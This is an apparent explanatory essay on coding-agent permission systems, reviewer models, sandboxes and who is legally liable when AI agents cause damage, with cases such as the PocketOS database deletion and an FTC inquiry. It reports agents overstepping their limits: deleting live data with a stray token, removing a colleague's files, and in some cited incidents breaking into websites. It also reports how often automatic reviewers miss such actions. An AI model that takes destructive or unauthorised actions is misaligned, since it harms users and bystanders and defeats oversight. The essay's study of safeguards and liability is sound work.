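Approval prompts resemble the old advice to C programmers to check lengths, since both rely on a person to notice every dangerous case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's longer plans, so they do read some things.

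Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a practice project. At some point in each session, the firm replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands.

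Having people check whatever auto mode let through would have helped little in this experiment, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but the gap is still very large. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most of its customers, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

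Sandboxes also reduce the problem, by making many requests unnecessary. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, approval requests fell by 84 percent, and people are more likely to read requests that rarely appear. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that somebody has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking permission. Many of these rules allowed, for example, any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Such a rule is like an `unsafe` block without the label, because it looks narrow and the user may not realise what it permits. Auto mode ignores these rules.

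In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (May 2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM argued that people who build agents need ready-made protection more than lessons in security. The researchers had broken into both commercial agent products they tested. The developers of one had assumed that a user who assigned it a job was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues replied that approval is not a reliable boundary, because the agent may read text that its user cannot see. They want researchers to supply "plug-and-play" tools, such as a secure sandbox that a developer can add with a simple command.

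Wurster and van Oorschot made a similar case for programming libraries in 2008. Eykholt and colleagues did not test whether ready-made tools would have protected the two products, but a study of developers gives their argument some support. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software with AI models and surveyed 86 more. Most knew the risks well, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when choosing a model. They also complained of poor documentation and a lack of clear guidance, so better information would probably help too.

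### What did the user mean?

The comparison with memory safety fails when the rule is "do what the user meant". In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and two rival products. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The user means only their own files, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approves.

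The three reviewers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Claude Code's reviewer did best, but it stopped only 11 of 24. It did well in Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Actions that go beyond the user's wishes are harder to catch, because a command that deletes a colleague's old file looks just like one that deletes your own.

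Of the 143 unwanted actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as that the agent could delete only Alex's files. With the limits stated, the reviewers approved between 8 and 26 percent of the 132 actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the new requests, they proposed no unwanted actions in 384 attempts.

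So just stating the limits might prevent a good deal of damage. But Yang and colleagues already knew which files the agent was allowed to delete, while a real user has to foresee what might go wrong. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off limits. Asking them to do so every time is like asking C programmers to supply the right length with every copy. A product could instead set the most common limits by default, such as restricting each agent to its own user's files.

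An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. *SNARE* (2026) describes 10,000 runs in which coding agents worked on harmless tasks, and this happened in 19.5 percent of them. The experiment deliberately favoured situations that tempted agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. CaMeL would not help here, because it trusts the planning model, which may write a bad plan even without an attack. Kolluri and colleagues admit that Prudentia has the same limitation.

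Agents' behaviour also changes from one model to the next, whereas an out-of-bounds access is the same event today as it was in Hoare's compiler in the 1960s, and a bounds check catches it every time. In the *SNARE* experiment, the worst combination of agent and model overreached nearly 12 times as often as the best. A newer or stronger model is not always safer. When Yang and colleagues gave one product's reviewer a stronger model, it approved 82 of 84 unwanted actions, up from 77. Anthropic has found that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways that nobody thought to forbid. A company therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

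The last difference is that useful agents need dangerous powers. A bounds check takes time, but it never stops a correct program from working, because a correct program never needs to write outside its buffers. But an agent often needs to delete files, spend money or send messages to do its job. In 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down one of the company's internal services. A year later such access was routine, because it made the developers more productive.

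### Sorting the failures

A boundary can rule out some of these failures completely, while better models, clearer requests and automatic review can only make others rarer:

| Failure | What could rule it out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a powerful token meant for something else | narrow tokens, or tokens kept where the agent can't reach them | it misuses a token that it needs |
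| The agent permanently deletes stored data | a delay before deletion and separate backups | work stops until somebody restores the data |
| A stranger's text adds an action to the agent's plan | a design such as CaMeL | the text makes a summary misleading |
| The agent misunderstands what its user wants | nothing | it does damage that its permissions allow |

The deletion at PocketOS involved several of these failures, one after another:

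1. *The agent decided to fix a login problem by deleting a volume.* This was a misunderstanding of the task, not an attack. Crane later called the kind of written rules that had failed to prevent it "advisory, not enforcing". A better model might have made the mistake less likely.
2. *It found a token in an unrelated file.* A sandbox without that file would have ruled this out.
3. *The token allowed it to delete the live database.* A token limited to web addresses would have ruled this out too.
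4. *Railway deleted the volume and its backups at once.* The delay that Railway has since introduced would have let Crane undo the deletion on Saturday morning.

Any one of the last three boundaries would have saved the bookings, though the agent might still have deleted something in the test environment and set PocketOS back an afternoon.

If Crane had instead used the agent to manage his live storage, it would have needed a token that could delete volumes, and neither the sandbox nor a narrower token would have stopped it from choosing the wrong one. Only the delay and a separate backup would have protected the data. If the agent had been sending customers their booking records and had sent them to the wrong people, neither the delay nor the backup would have helped.

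## Who is legally answerable for what an AI agent does?

No design prevents every failure, so some agents will do damage that somebody has to pay for. The agent can't pay, because it owns nothing and courts don't treat software as a person that a victim can sue. One of the people or companies involved has to bear the loss, and which one depends largely on the kind of claim the victim brings.

### Ann's missing records

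Suppose Boris runs a small bookkeeping firm and keeps the accounts of Ann's bakery. He pays $50 a month for an AI agent and asks it to tidy his storage. The agent permanently deletes Ann's records, and she loses $30,000 rebuilding them and paying a penalty for filing her taxes late. Ann is Boris's customer but has never dealt with the company that makes the agent.

Ann's most obvious claim is for negligence against Boris, the deployer. She must show that he failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by letting the agent delete files he had no copy of. If he took every precaution a sensible bookkeeper would take, she cannot recover her loss in negligence, though her contract with him may give her more protection.

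She could instead bring a product liability claim against the maker, which requires a defect in the agent but no proof of carelessness. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and many refuse such claims when the loss is purely financial. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software but not damage to professional data, so it wouldn't help a bakery.

Under US consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If the maker had advertised that its agent never deletes anything without asking, the FTC could order the maker to stop making that claim. Ann can't sue under that federal law, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for victims. Many states have their own consumer laws that let individuals sue.

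| Rule | What someone has to show | Who bears the $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Boris was careless | Boris, or Ann if he was careful |
| Product liability | the agent was defective | the maker, if the law covers this kind of loss |
| Contract between Boris and the maker | the maker broke its promises | mostly Boris, if the contract has a low cap |
| Consumer protection | the maker misled or unfairly harmed customers | often still Ann, though the maker may have to change its product |

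### What the contract moves to the user

If Boris pays Ann, he will want the maker to reimburse him, but his contract with the maker probably limits how much he can recover. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under the same cap, Boris could recover at most $600 and would bear the other $29,400.

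Under the same terms, users were to evaluate the accuracy of the output, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. That is reasonable for someone who receives a draft letter, but it fits an agent badly, because a deletion has already happened by the time Boris can review the output. He could review each action beforehand, but people who approve many requests miss most of the dangerous ones, as hired testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

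A cap in Boris's contract does not bind Ann, who never agreed to it. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional made this point about bystanders in general and added that somebody has to bear the loss, so leaving it with a blameless victim also needs a justification. But the maker can still protect itself through an indemnity, a clause in which Boris promises to cover whatever the maker has to pay Ann.

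The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a product liability bill for US states that would void such clauses when the maker develops the most advanced models. The bill presents this as protection for small businesses, and a customer like Boris could not negotiate the terms of a $50 subscription.

### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada has tried blaming its chatbot in front of a tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

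Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

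The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information, whereas Boris's agent deleted files. The decision's reasoning would still make it hard for Boris to excuse himself to Ann by blaming the agent. The case did not decide whether the maker is liable, because Moffatt claimed only against the airline.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make claims of this kind easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, including from Brando Benifei, a member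 of the European Parliament, after this year's incidents. Part of the new debate is about harm that agents do during testing, before anyone has bought the product.

### The man who wielded the hammer

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the clearest official statement on the question in the United States. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him how the law applied to the OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health website. Ferguson said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. AI companies had announced that their agents escaped control, he said, but the audit trails showed that the agents had done what people told them to do. In his view, "the man who wielded the hammer" ought to suffer the consequences. The longest quotations from his answer are in Bolt (2026), *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning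 to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, an article for the conservative website Townhall.

The principle also applies to businesses that buy agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reported it as a warning that these businesses could not disclaim responsibility when something goes wrong. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan concludes from Ferguson's interest in audit trails that companies will need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the software enforced.

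Ferguson is right that a company should not escape liability by calling its product rogue. But his account of the facts is too simple, because some agents, like the one at PocketOS, have done damage that nobody ordered. Someone can still be legally responsible for an act they didn't order. For example, an employer usually has to pay when a delivery driver hits a pedestrian on the job.

The FTC had already begun to investigate Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, a senior official confirmed on 30 September. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* called the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. According to the official, the inquiry became more urgent after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agency also wanted information from METR, because Anthropic and OpenAI had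 both used it to investigate their incidents.

The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each runs to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They ask for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials may matter most, because a company that promised more safety than it delivered has committed an ordinary deception, even if the technology is new. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. At that time, it had not brought a case against either company over the incidents.

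### Is this consistent with the Rytr dissent?

Two years earlier, in 2024, Ferguson was an ordinary commissioner and dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. By Zweifel-Keegan's account, he argued that the law on unfair practices requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive stretched the agency's powers and could discourage innovation. After he became chair, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order.

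The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. Both hold the person who uses the tool responsible. In Rytr's case, that was a customer writing fake reviews. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents, so each was both toolmaker and user. The evidence of harm also differed, since Ferguson had objected to punishing Rytr for what might happen, while Hugging Face had been attacked.

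Ferguson's emphasis has changed. In the Rytr dissent he wanted to give the AI industry space "to realize its full potential". *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that as late as April 2026 he told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become an all-purpose AI regulator. But he still thinks existing law should be tried before Congress writes more, and the agency remains wary of holding developers responsible for what their customers do. In July it proposed a policy against secretly steering AI products away from truthful answers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* notes that the proposal lists compliance with state law among the possible motives for such steering, and discusses a Colorado law under which AI companies can be liable for discrimination that results from customers'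 use of their products.

Neither position settles Ann's case. Boris was using the agent, so Ferguson's principle seems to make him answerable. But Boris asked the agent to tidy his files and not to destroy them, so he didn't misuse the tool the way someone who writes fake reviews misuses Rytr. When a hammer's head flies off and breaks a neighbour's window, people ask who made the hammer. Ferguson's approach allows for that question, because he wanted to try existing laws first, including product liability.

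### What Congress has proposed

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents well enough for this to work. The main law against hacking, for example, applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that such laws are poorly suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to enter, a prosecutor may be unable to find any person who intended the break-in.

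Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close that gap. It would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). In the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

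The SAFE AI Act is a broader proposal from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline on 19 November, emphasising safety rules, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an "ambitious liability regime".

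This rule would suit Ann better than the others. She is a third party, nobody intended the deletion, and she might not have to prove that the agent was defective or that anyone was careless. Boris is a customer, so the rule might not help him if the agent had deleted his own accounts. Lawyers could also argue about whether deleting a file on Boris's computer is an action "against" Ann.

On 4 December 2026 the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028.

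### Makers or deployers?

The case for making deployers pay is that they control what the agent can access. Boris knows that the folder contains Ann's only records, while the maker doesn't know what is in it. He can copy the folder or keep the agent out of it. If the maker paid for every loss, Boris would have less reason to take either precaution, and the maker would have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones.

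Makers control the model and the product around it. They can test the agent on thousands of tasks, see failures across all their customers, and make it ask before permanently deleting anything. The Future of Life Institute uses a similar argument in a second model bill, which would place the cost of catastrophic harm on those whose activity creates the risk. The bill would exempt deployers and would not require victims to prove negligence or a defect. It wouldn't cover Ann, because her loss wasn't catastrophic.

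Suppose the maker has 10,000 customers like Boris, and each year 20 of them lose $30,000 each, or $600,000 in all. A separate backup would cost each customer $100 a year. The maker could spend $200,000 a year on a confirmation step that would prevent 15 of the 20 losses.

- **If customers bear the losses,** each expects to lose $60 a year on average, so a $100 backup looks like a waste of money. The confirmation step would cost $20 per customer and save each one $45. But customers can't easily tell which agents have a good one, so the maker may gain little by adding it.
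- **If the maker bears the losses,** the step costs it $200,000 and saves it $450,000, so it adds the step.
- **If they share the losses,** the maker adds the step as long as it bears more than about 44 percent of them (200,000/450,000).

The answer changes with the value of the data. If Boris kept records worth $10 million, the same risk of 20 in 10,000 would cost him $20,000 a year on average, and he should pay $100 for a backup. So even if makers should generally bear most of the loss, a deployer with unusually valuable data is often the one who can protect it most cheaply.

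A victim may also struggle to get the information needed to prove a case. To show that the agent was defective, Ann may need the maker's test results and an expert to interpret them, and the expert could cost more than she lost. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which a driver can already rely on when a new car's brakes fail on the first day. Under the proposal, a jury could hear a negligence claim without further evidence that the developer was careless if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

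The usual objection to strict liability for makers is that it would inhibit innovation. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls this the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In the example, the maker could cover all $600,000 by charging each customer $5 more a month, and if customers would abandon the agent over that increase, it was probably not worth much to them.

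The reply is weaker for software that people give away, because its developer can't raise the price and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Under the Future of Life Institute's second bill, a developer that releases a model for anyone to download would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it, including versions that other people had altered. Some developers would stop releasing such models. Whether that is bad depends on how dangerous the models are. Uncertainty about liability can also discourage companies that could afford the average loss, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that agents raise significant and unpredictable legal risks.

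### Sharing the loss

Cloud providers such as Amazon have long divided security with their customers. The provider secures the machines and the underlying service, and the customer secures whatever it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) reports that many early customers wrongly thought the provider was protecting their data. Its analysts, Dave Vellante and Krista Case, want a similar agreement for agents, covering who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

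Responsibility is harder to divide for agents. A cloud provider can separate its machines from the customer's files, but Ann's records were lost because of both Boris's permissions and the model's choice. A list of duties doesn't decide who pays when each side has done its part and the agent still deletes the wrong folder. If the maker writes the list, the maker can assign most of the duties to customers, as the contracts already do.

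A court can instead divide the loss after the event. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model, unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could then be jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and they divide it among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm. If a court finds the maker 60 percent responsible for Ann's loss and Boris 40 percent, she can collect all $30,000 from the maker, which can then claim $12,000 from Boris. If Boris has gone bankrupt, the maker loses the $12,000 and Ann is still paid in full.
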